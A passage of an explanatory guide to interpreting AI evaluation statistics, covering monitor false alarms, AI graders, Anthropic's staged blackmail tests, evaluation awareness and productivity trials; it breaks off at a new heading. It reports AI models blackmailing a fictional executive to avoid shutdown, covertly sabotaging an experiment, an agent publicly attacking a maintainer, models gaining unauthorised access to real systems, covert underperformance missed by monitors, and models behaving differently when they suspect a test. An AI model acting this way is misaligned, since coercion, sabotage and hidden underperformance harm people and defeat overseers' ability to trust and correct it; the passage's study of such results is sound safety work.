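A monitor whose alarms are 99% false can still be useful if checking an alarm takes little time and missing a real case would do serious harm. Reviewers who check every alarm read about 1% of the sessions and find 90% of the misconduct. At five minutes per session, that takes about 840 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours to read all million sessions.

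A second monitor can narrow the search further. If it has the same error rates and examines only the 10,089 alarms, it will confirm 81 of the real ones and about 100 of the false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms will be real. This works only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same harmless phrase, the second will confirm the first one's false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Pausing a session until a person reviews it does little harm. If each session belonged to a different customer, automatically closing flagged customers' accounts would punish about 110 innocent customers for every guilty one.

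A low number of alarms does not prove that misconduct is rare. The 90% sensitivity would normally come from tests on known examples, and a model may misbehave in ways those examples don't cover. For instance, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research.

### When an AI grades the evaluation

Many evaluations use a language model to mark the answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Like a detector, the model makes two kinds of mistake. It rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, so the percentage it reports generally differs from the true score.

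In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend a correction from 1978. It uses the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity accepts 60% of a model's answers. The corrected score is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. If the model gives 571 correct answers out of 1,000, the grader accepts 514 of them and 86 of the 429 wrong answers, for a total of 600.

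This grader raises scores below 67% and lowers scores above 67%. A model with a true score of 20% would appear to score 34%, and one with a true score of 90% would appear to score 83%. The 70-point gap between them would shrink to 49 points, so a reader would underestimate how much better the stronger model is.

The correction widens the margin of error because testers have to estimate the grader's error rates from answers that people have also marked. With 1,000 test answers, the uncorrected 60% seems to have a margin of about 3 points either way. If the error rates come from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the corrected 57% has a margin of about 8 points. Even a million test answers would only reduce that to about 7, so beyond a certain point testers gain more from having people mark more answers than from running the AI grader on more.

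Using people alone is sometimes better. On votes from Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven AI graders they tested would give a more precise result than using the same number of human judgements directly on the test. On an easier benchmark, an AI grader with the correction did better.

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same, but the base rate can change, so it still works if the models in the main test are much better or worse than those in the human-marked sample. If the grader is more lenient with long answers, and one model writes longer answers than another, a single correction for both will give misleading results.

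Testers can deal with this by estimating error rates separately for different groups. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using text detectors on 5.1 million web pages. They let the error rates vary with features such as a page's language, and let the false-positive rate also vary with the page's length and type of web address. They estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. A detector can help estimate how common AI writing is even when its result for a single page is unreliable, because researchers can subtract the expected number of false flags from the total without knowing which flags are false.

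## Claude's blackmail rate: from a staged test to ordinary use

The previous section used an invented misconduct rate of one in every 10,000 sessions, but Anthropic has published measured rates for blackmail. In 2025 it reported that its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional person in 84% of the runs of one test and 96% of the runs of another. Anthropic designed both tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often Claude blackmails anyone in ordinary use.

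### The test with the compromising emails

The first test appeared in May 2025 in the model's system card, the safety report Anthropic published when it launched the model. According to the passage Willison quoted, Claude could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when they implied that the new system had different values.

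In June, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) extended the idea to 16 models from several developers. In the test scenario, the model manages a company's email, and its instructions give it a goal. It receives information that the company is moving away from this goal, that an executive will shut the model down that afternoon, and that the executive is having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. The intervals below use the Wilson method.

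| Model | Blackmail rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 90–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 90–98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 71–87% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 71–87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 70–86% |

Some models blackmailed the executive far less often. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario. In an adapted version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

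Anthropic also changed the scenario to find out what drove the behaviour. When the emails contained no threat to the model and no conflict with its goal, blackmail fell to almost zero. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't stop it.

In another version, the instructions told Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Any average of these two rates is far below 96%, so adding the question probably changed the model's behavior. The runs were also grouped by the model's own answers, and whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. The gap therefore doesn't prove that believing the situation was real caused more blackmail.

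### Two headlines and Anthropic's caveats

PC Gamer's headline said Claude resorted to blackmail in 84% of "rollouts", or runs of a test, but didn't mention the scenario. The article did describe the emails and warned that the figure "requires context". VentureBeat's headline said leading models had a blackmail rate of up to 96% "against executives", but didn't mention that the executive was fictional. "Up to" also means that 96% was the highest result among many models.

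Anthropic's own caveats were much stronger. It wrote in June 2025 that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. It also said that it had deliberately left the models few options other than failing or causing harm, and had put the important facts so close together that blackmail may have seemed the obvious next step.

Other outlets kept closer to what the test showed. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) claimed only that the model could do these things, which the test supports. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and concluded that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning when its ethical options were closed off.

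### Why 96% in the test could mean almost none in use

Three quantities are easy to mix up here: the blackmail rate inside the scenario, how often such a situation arises, and the blackmail rate in ordinary use. If *a* is the share of sessions in which such a situation arises, *r* is the rate inside it, and *o* is the rate in all other sessions, then

rate in ordinary use = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*o*

Anthropic measured *r*. Suppose *r* is 96% and the model never blackmails anyone in other situations, so *o* is zero. The table shows the result for different values of *a*.

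| How often such a situation arises | Blackmail attempts per million sessions |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,600 |

The same test result fits every row. A more precise estimate of *r* would hardly help, because moving from one end of its interval to the other changes each row by less than a tenth. (The AI-text detectors had the same problem, since their error rates meant little without the base rate.)

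Even *r* may not apply to real situations that look similar. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves both a threat to the model and a damaging secret, but the model could also object openly or ask another manager for help. If it attempted blackmail in only 1% of those sessions, there would be one attempt per million sessions instead of 96.

Nobody has published a value for *a*. There is at least one known case of coercion outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a code change from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The case shows that such things happen, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many sessions such agents had run, and in how many of them a person had got in the agent's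 way.

A single case of blackmail in the staged test would have shown that the behaviour was possible, and 96 cases in 100 runs show that it was no fluke in that scenario. Opus 4 had already been through Anthropic's safety training, so the training hadn't removed the behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* later said this was probably because nearly all of that training had used ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools to act with. Blackmail almost disappeared when Anthropic removed the threat and the conflict, so the test also gave developers a good idea of which situations to worry about.

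### Talking apes and scheming machines

The blackmail test is part of a wider body of research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK government's AISI compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., *Lessons from a Chimp*).

Ape language research had produced wonderful anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see, and funding for the field collapsed.

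Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming repeats the old mistakes. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as having beliefs and intentions that the results don't establish. They think the blackmail test reveals little about the model's propensity, or its tendency to blackmail without such steering, because the test blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

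They also suspect that much of the alarm over scheming tests comes from the menacing story. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, might switch between the two. Many scheming tests have the same kind of conflict, but nobody would see the dessert case as a danger to humanity.

The first two criticisms apply less to the blackmail test than to some of the other studies discussed, because Anthropic ran it 100 times per model and included versions without the threat and the conflict. The point about propensity is right, and it is why the 96% can't be used as a forecast.

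They anticipate the objection that a model capable of scheming is a risk whether or not it has the propensity to scheme. They answer that this is a lesser risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. But some models in Anthropic's test blackmailed the executive despite explicit instructions not to, so they were not fully compliant.

The best reply came from other researchers at AISI, after an accident in July 2026. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently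 reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Summerfield and colleagues compared a model in a staged test to an actor, whose crimes on stage reveal nothing about how the actor behaves elsewhere. This comparison is much less reassuring if the model often can't tell, or doesn't check, whether it is in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real. That is a good argument for running staged tests and acting on the results, but the rates in those tests still don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

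### How later Claude models scored

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in the test. A fall from 96% to zero is far too large to be luck. Whether it means the models became safer in general depends on how Anthropic achieved it.

Training on situations similar to a test can improve the score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios resembling the test. But in situations very unlike its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

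Anthropic then looked for training that would carry over to new situations. It measured the average rate of misconduct across three staged tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime). Training an older model on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting those examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values and ethics brought the rate down to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, achieved the same improvement. This last result is the most encouraging because the conversations are so unlike the tests.

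Another reason for caution about the perfect scores is that Anthropic itself doubted the results of the first model in the series, Haiku 4.5. In October 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a passage from the model's system card in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for an expanded version of the test. The model had often said it thought it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative of real extreme situations.

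New scenarios still bring out misconduct. In one by Lynch and colleagues, the model works at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that is about to run. They ran it 20 times on each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs (Wilson interval 34% to 74%), and Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one. The other ten models, including five Claude models, never acted secretly. But Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 runs and told the team about it, while Opus 4.7 did so in 2.

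Lynch and colleagues advise against ranking models by these rates. They had searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and refined this one on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. A model may have a low rate only because it wasn't tested on a version of the scenario that would lead it to blackmail.

### What zero cases can rule out

The opposite mistake is to read zero cases as zero risk. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a single case is

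(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Independent trials without a case | Upper 95% limit | Cases this allows in a million similar occasions |
|---|---|---|
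| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Finding no blackmail in 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with up to 3,000 cases in a million similar occasions. That figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true number may well be zero. But if the true rate were one in 100,000, a test with 1,000 trials would produce no cases 99% of the time, while a service with 10 million similar occasions a day would have about 100 cases a day.

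In the sabotage scenario, the ten models without secret sabotage had 200 clean runs between them, which gives a limit of 1.5% for their average rate. Each model had only 20 runs, though, so the limit for any one of them is about 14%. (The rule gives 15%, since it is slightly too high for small numbers. The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, goes up to 16%.)

Whether the runs are independent matters as much here as in the cheating table. Haiku 4.5's system card described the expanded blackmail test as many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model always acts the same way within a core scenario, a thousand clean runs amount to only three trials. The exact limit for three trials is 63%, so the model might misbehave in more than half of all scenarios of that kind.

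The other condition is "similar occasions", and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much it matters. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests where the models had been told they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

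Four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from work in which such a break-in could hardly have happened. Anthropic found three of the four in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That is one in 47,000, about 2,500 times the first rate. Someone about to run another such test needs the second rate, and neither applies to a customer who asks Claude for help with a spreadsheet.

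### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller test

Three million clean trials would be expensive and still would not rule out a rate of one in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Anthropic researchers proposed a cheaper method. They estimate how likely each question is to produce a bad answer, which they call the question's elicitation probability. This probability can be far too small to detect in ordinary testing, but researchers can calculate it for a specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

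A few questions are much riskier than the rest, and a larger set will probably include one that is riskier than any in a smaller set. The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably with the number of questions. They convert each question's elicitation probability, *p*, into the score −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest questions, the share with a score above any given level falls exponentially as that level rises. They fit this pattern to the top results of a small test and extend it to a larger number of questions.

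In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves the exponent.

| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the riskiest question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 |

A tester who asked 1,000 questions would almost certainly see no bad answers. But the trend in the first two rows is enough to predict that one question in a million would produce a bad answer about 10% of the time. The researchers successfully forecast results for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, including results on help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions.

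The forecast assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of what users will ask. If users start giving the model a new kind of work, or attackers look for weak points, the old trend may not hold. The pattern among the riskiest questions also has to continue beyond the range anyone has checked. The method couldn't convert the 96% into a rate for ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the blackmail scenario rather than drawing it from real sessions. That would require a sample of real email work and an estimate of how likely blackmail was in each case.

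### When the model suspects a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's stated or inferred recognition that it may be in a test, can make that assumption false. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The match with Opus 4's blackmail rate is a coincidence. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

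The model can consider the possibility without believing it, and the 96% doesn't show that it changed its behaviour, but it does make a change harder to detect. At that rate, only four of 100 runs would be free of such thoughts. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all four, its rate of misconduct when it suspects nothing could be as high as 53%.

Growing awareness of being tested could lower a model's score on its own. Suppose a model, like Opus 4, blackmails someone in 55.1% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and in 6.5% when it thinks it is in a test. If it thinks it is in a test half of the time, its measured rate will be about 31%. If a later version thinks so 96% of the time and is otherwise identical, its rate will be about 8%. A reader might credit better safety training for this drop of nearly three quarters, although the later version would be just as likely to blackmail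 someone when it thought the situation was real.

A high staged rate can also overstate the danger, because a model may play along with an obviously fictional drama and do things it would never do to a real person. So awareness of being tested casts doubt on both the 96% and the later zeros, and a reader who knows how common that awareness is still can't tell which way to adjust.

That requires measuring the effect of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Mythos 5.2's system card barely does this. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. The 43% also isn't comparable to AISI's 96%, which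 counts cases in which the model considered at all that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

Lynch and colleagues compared behaviour in runs where the model said it suspected a test with behaviour in runs where it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. The difference of 8 percentage points has a margin of roughly 45 points either way, so the runs are too few to show whether suspicion and sabotage are related. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, which would put some runs in the wrong group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of the company's safety case, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

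## Two trials of people working with AI: no detected effect and an outdated effect

Most of the tests described so far measure what an AI system does by itself, but a randomised controlled trial can measure what people achieve with its help. Researchers divide people, or their tasks, at random into a group with AI and a group without, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. One trial in biology found no statistically significant effect, which is easy to misread as proof that AI made no difference. Another found that AI slowed programmers down, and people kept repeating that result after the tools had changed.

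### Nine successes among 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether chatbots help beginners with practical laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had eight weeks, and the scientists who judged the work didn't know who was in which group.

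The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without chatbots succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with chatbots (5.2%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable to chatbots if they made no difference, was 0.759. Nine people succeeded, four of them in the chatbot group. If chatbots had no effect, each of the nine was about equally likely to be in either group, and at least four would be in the chatbot group about 76% of the time. This does not mean there is a 76% chance that chatbots have no effect, because the result might also be unsurprising if they help a little.

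With only nine successes, a significant result was hard to get. At the usual 5% threshold, at least eight of the nine would have had to be in the chatbot group.

### A trial that would usually miss a doubling

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the chatbot group. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large (the trial's statistical power). But the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected.

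At the trial's actual success rate, its power was about 36% if chatbots doubled the odds of success and 73% if they tripled them. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial of this size would miss that improvement nearly two times in three. Detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 600 participants, about four times as many as the trial had.

"No significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference", because a trial with low power will usually find no significant difference whether or not there is a real one. The interval shows which effects the trial ruled out.

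### Reading the interval from both ends

Suppose 66 of every 1,000 novices succeed without a chatbot, as in the internet group. The table shows how many would succeed with one at different risk ratios.

| Risk ratio | Successes per 1,000 with chatbots | Compatible with the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 16 | Yes, the lower end of the interval |
| 1 (no effect) | 66 | Yes |
| 2.15 (the effect the researchers planned for) | 141 | Yes |
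| 2.62 | 172 | Yes, the upper end |
| 5 | 329 | No |

At the lower end, chatbots would prevent three quarters of the successes, perhaps by giving beginners wrong advice. At the upper end, more than 100 extra people in every 1,000 would succeed. The trial rules out more extreme effects, such as a fivefold benefit, but its results are consistent with both a large harm and a large benefit. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have turned a 21% disadvantage into an 18% advantage.

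The trial was much more informative about how few novices succeed. The Wilson interval for the chatbot group's success rate is 2% to 13%, which rules out the planned 40.4%, although the planned ratio of 2.15 is still possible.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the combined results from all five tasks. For the three core tasks together, it gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that chatbots helped. For a typical new task of the same kind, it gave a risk ratio of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. These estimates use more of the data, including the chatbot group's better results on four of the five tasks. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the effect on one task helps predict the effect on another.

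Active Site also reports that the chatbot group was ahead at 16 of 17 steps within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are clustered. Anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a few more people starting a task can put a group ahead at every step that follows.

### Reassurance and alarm from the same trial

The paper's abstract concludes that the chatbots "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The same sentence mentions a modest benefit, and the main result is consistent with a doubling, which many people would call substantial. A quick reader could miss this and take the conclusion as an all-clear.

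Some experts found the result reassuring. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would succeed without chatbots and 27% with them. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

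A small reduction in the estimate is reasonable, because far fewer novices succeeded than the forecasters had expected. But it would be wrong to reduce it on the grounds that chatbots don't help, because the interval includes the 2.25-fold increase in success that the forecasters had expected from chatbots.

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), concluded that mid-2025 models posed less risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. The author also warned that the trial may underestimate what the models can do in practice, since many participants may have been slow to learn how to use them. Four new leading models also came out during the trial.

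Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, gives the opposite impression. It gives the chatbot group's success rate on a single task and leaves out the 55% who succeeded without chatbots. The difference was about 14 points (p = 0.059), so the chatbots appear to account for at most about a fifth of the 69%.

Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was 17 points and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants chose whether to keep coming, so the remaining groups were no longer purely random. It was also the only significant difference in success rates among about ten comparisons, and one can easily occur by chance.

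### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR's trial of software developers did find a significant effect. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers listed jobs that needed doing on large, mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 jobs, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

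The jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. A job that would take an hour without AI would therefore take about 71 minutes with it, or anywhere from 61 to 83. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI jobs happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with estimates that the developers had made before the draw.)

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would mean 48 minutes for the one-hour job. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

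METR thought this mistaken belief was a more reliable finding than the slowdown, and considered leading with "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" (METR, 2025). The lower end of the interval for the slowdown was close to zero, while the whole interval was far from what the developers believed. METR also suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models. It still reported the slowdown prominently, because the result was a real measurement and playing it down might have served METR's own views about AI.

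### From sixteen people to all programmers

METR expected people to overgeneralise from the result, so it labelled its main chart with the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of tasks. In the paper, METR also warns that the result doesn't mean AI fails to help most developers, and suggests that AI might make people much faster on small new projects or on code they don't know.

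People soon left out those details when describing the trial. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes it as showing that "developers who used AI tools were 20% slower than those who didn't". This wording extends the result to developers in general. It also changes the comparison, since the trial compared the same developers' tasks with and without AI, rather than AI users with non-users.

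The Chinese news item *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (Sina, July 2026) claims in its headline that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%, and mentions experienced open-source developers only in the text below. Even for them the number is slightly wrong, because taking 19% longer means getting about 16% less done per hour. A larger problem is that the measurements were more than a year old by then, and METR had published newer ones five months earlier.

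The sample was unusual as well as small. Domenic, one of the 16 developers, worked on a project that tries to reproduce most of a web browser in JavaScript. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The paper found evidence that the developers' long experience with their projects was one cause of the slowdown, because it left AI less to contribute. A larger trial of similar developers would have measured their slowdown more precisely, but it would not have shown how AI affects a beginner at a start-up.

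### The update, and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | A one-hour job takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
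| 10 of the original 16, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. There is stronger evidence that the effect changed among the original developers. If we treat their earlier and later results as separate samples, the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the two intervals overlap slightly.

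METR called the second row "a speedup of -18%", and the double negative caused confusion. *Vibe Coding*, a research review from August 2026, apparently mistook the −18% for a slowdown like the earlier 19%, since it states that the update left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrected posts that made the opposite mistake and claimed METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. METR itself considered the data too compromised to give a reliable figure.

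The trial had a selection problem because more developers refused to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that might take them 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

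Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour jobs. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the developer withholds 30 of the jobs where AI would help, the trial includes only 70 jobs, and AI saves 5 hours on them, or about 7%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it covers only the jobs that developers submit.

Some developers also left jobs unfinished when random assignment ruled out AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If people abandon the slowest jobs, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it was. METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate the benefit, but calls them "only very weak evidence" of its size.

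*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much difference the missing people and tasks could make. The data showed an overall speed-up of 6%. Under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, the estimate rose to about 20%, which the paper presents as an illustration, not a best guess.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said in brief that the results suggest newer models "cause material acceleration", then added that the method had become unreliable. The two intervals don't establish that conclusion, although it may well be right and METR's conversations with the developers supported it.

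### Later measurements

In spring 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times (METR, 2026). Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data that needed only a glance.

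Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may consist largely of people with strong views about AI. Another reason for caution is that developers in the earlier trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that finding, reported smaller gains than any other group.

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the gains in finished software were smaller. With AI agents, colleagues spent longer reviewing the code and asked for more corrections. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar gap in another study, in which developers with AI wrote much more code but their releases of new software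 didn't increase as much. A trial that times single jobs can't detect a backlog elsewhere in the company.

METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), gave every participant AI. It randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and all of them spent eight hours making the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so nobody had that reason to refuse. But the 1.8 compares two models on one task, so it would be a mistake to report that AI makes researchers 1.8 times as fast.

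### What each result supported on the day it appeared

The two trials called for different remedies. More participants would have reduced the uncertainty in the biology result. If METR had recruited 1,600 developers in early 2025, it would have a very precise estimate of the effect of tools that few people still use. The time horizons METR measures for AI models were doubling about every four months in that period, so a year later the best models could handle tasks roughly eight times as long.

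On 18 February 2026, an official responsible for biosecurity could have used the biology trial as evidence that few novices, with or without a mid-2025 chatbot, would complete such work in eight weeks. The trial gave no good reason to relax safeguards. If underestimating the danger is the worse mistake, the upper end of the interval matters most, and at that end chatbots would multiply success by 2.6. The trial also provided no evidence about experts or the models already on sale by February. The sensible next step was to pay for a larger trial with newer models. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and its senior author recommends running such trials about twice a year.

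A university that wanted chatbots to help beginners in its teaching laboratories, by contrast, would have done better to run a small trial of its own than to make a large purchase, because the same interval did not prove a benefit or rule out harm.

In July 2025, a manager whose experienced programmers maintained a large, old project had good reason to doubt that AI was saving them time, even if they all felt that it was. Copying the trial's method made more sense than banning the tools, because the interval for the slowdown went as low as 2% and the models kept changing. The manager could toss a coin to decide whether to allow AI on each job, record the times over a few weeks, and repeat the test when the tools changed. A manager with junior staff or a new project had even more reason to measure, because the trial hadn't covered their situation.

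By February 2026 neither manager could use the 19% as an estimate for current tools. Deciding by coin toss which jobs would be done with AI had also become harder, because programmers might withhold jobs or refuse to work without it. The managers could still give half the team a new model and the other half the old one, as METR did in November. That would help them decide whether an upgrade was worth its price, but it wouldn't show how much they would lose by giving up AI altogether.

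## How readers understand numbers and uncertainty: the experiments

The managers and officials in the previous section could act sensibly only if they understood the interval they were shown, and many readers don't understand intervals. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this by giving randomly assigned groups of people the same facts in different forms. Most of their experiments used medical tests, unemployment figures or invented games, so applying the findings to AI results requires some care.

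### Counts and percentages

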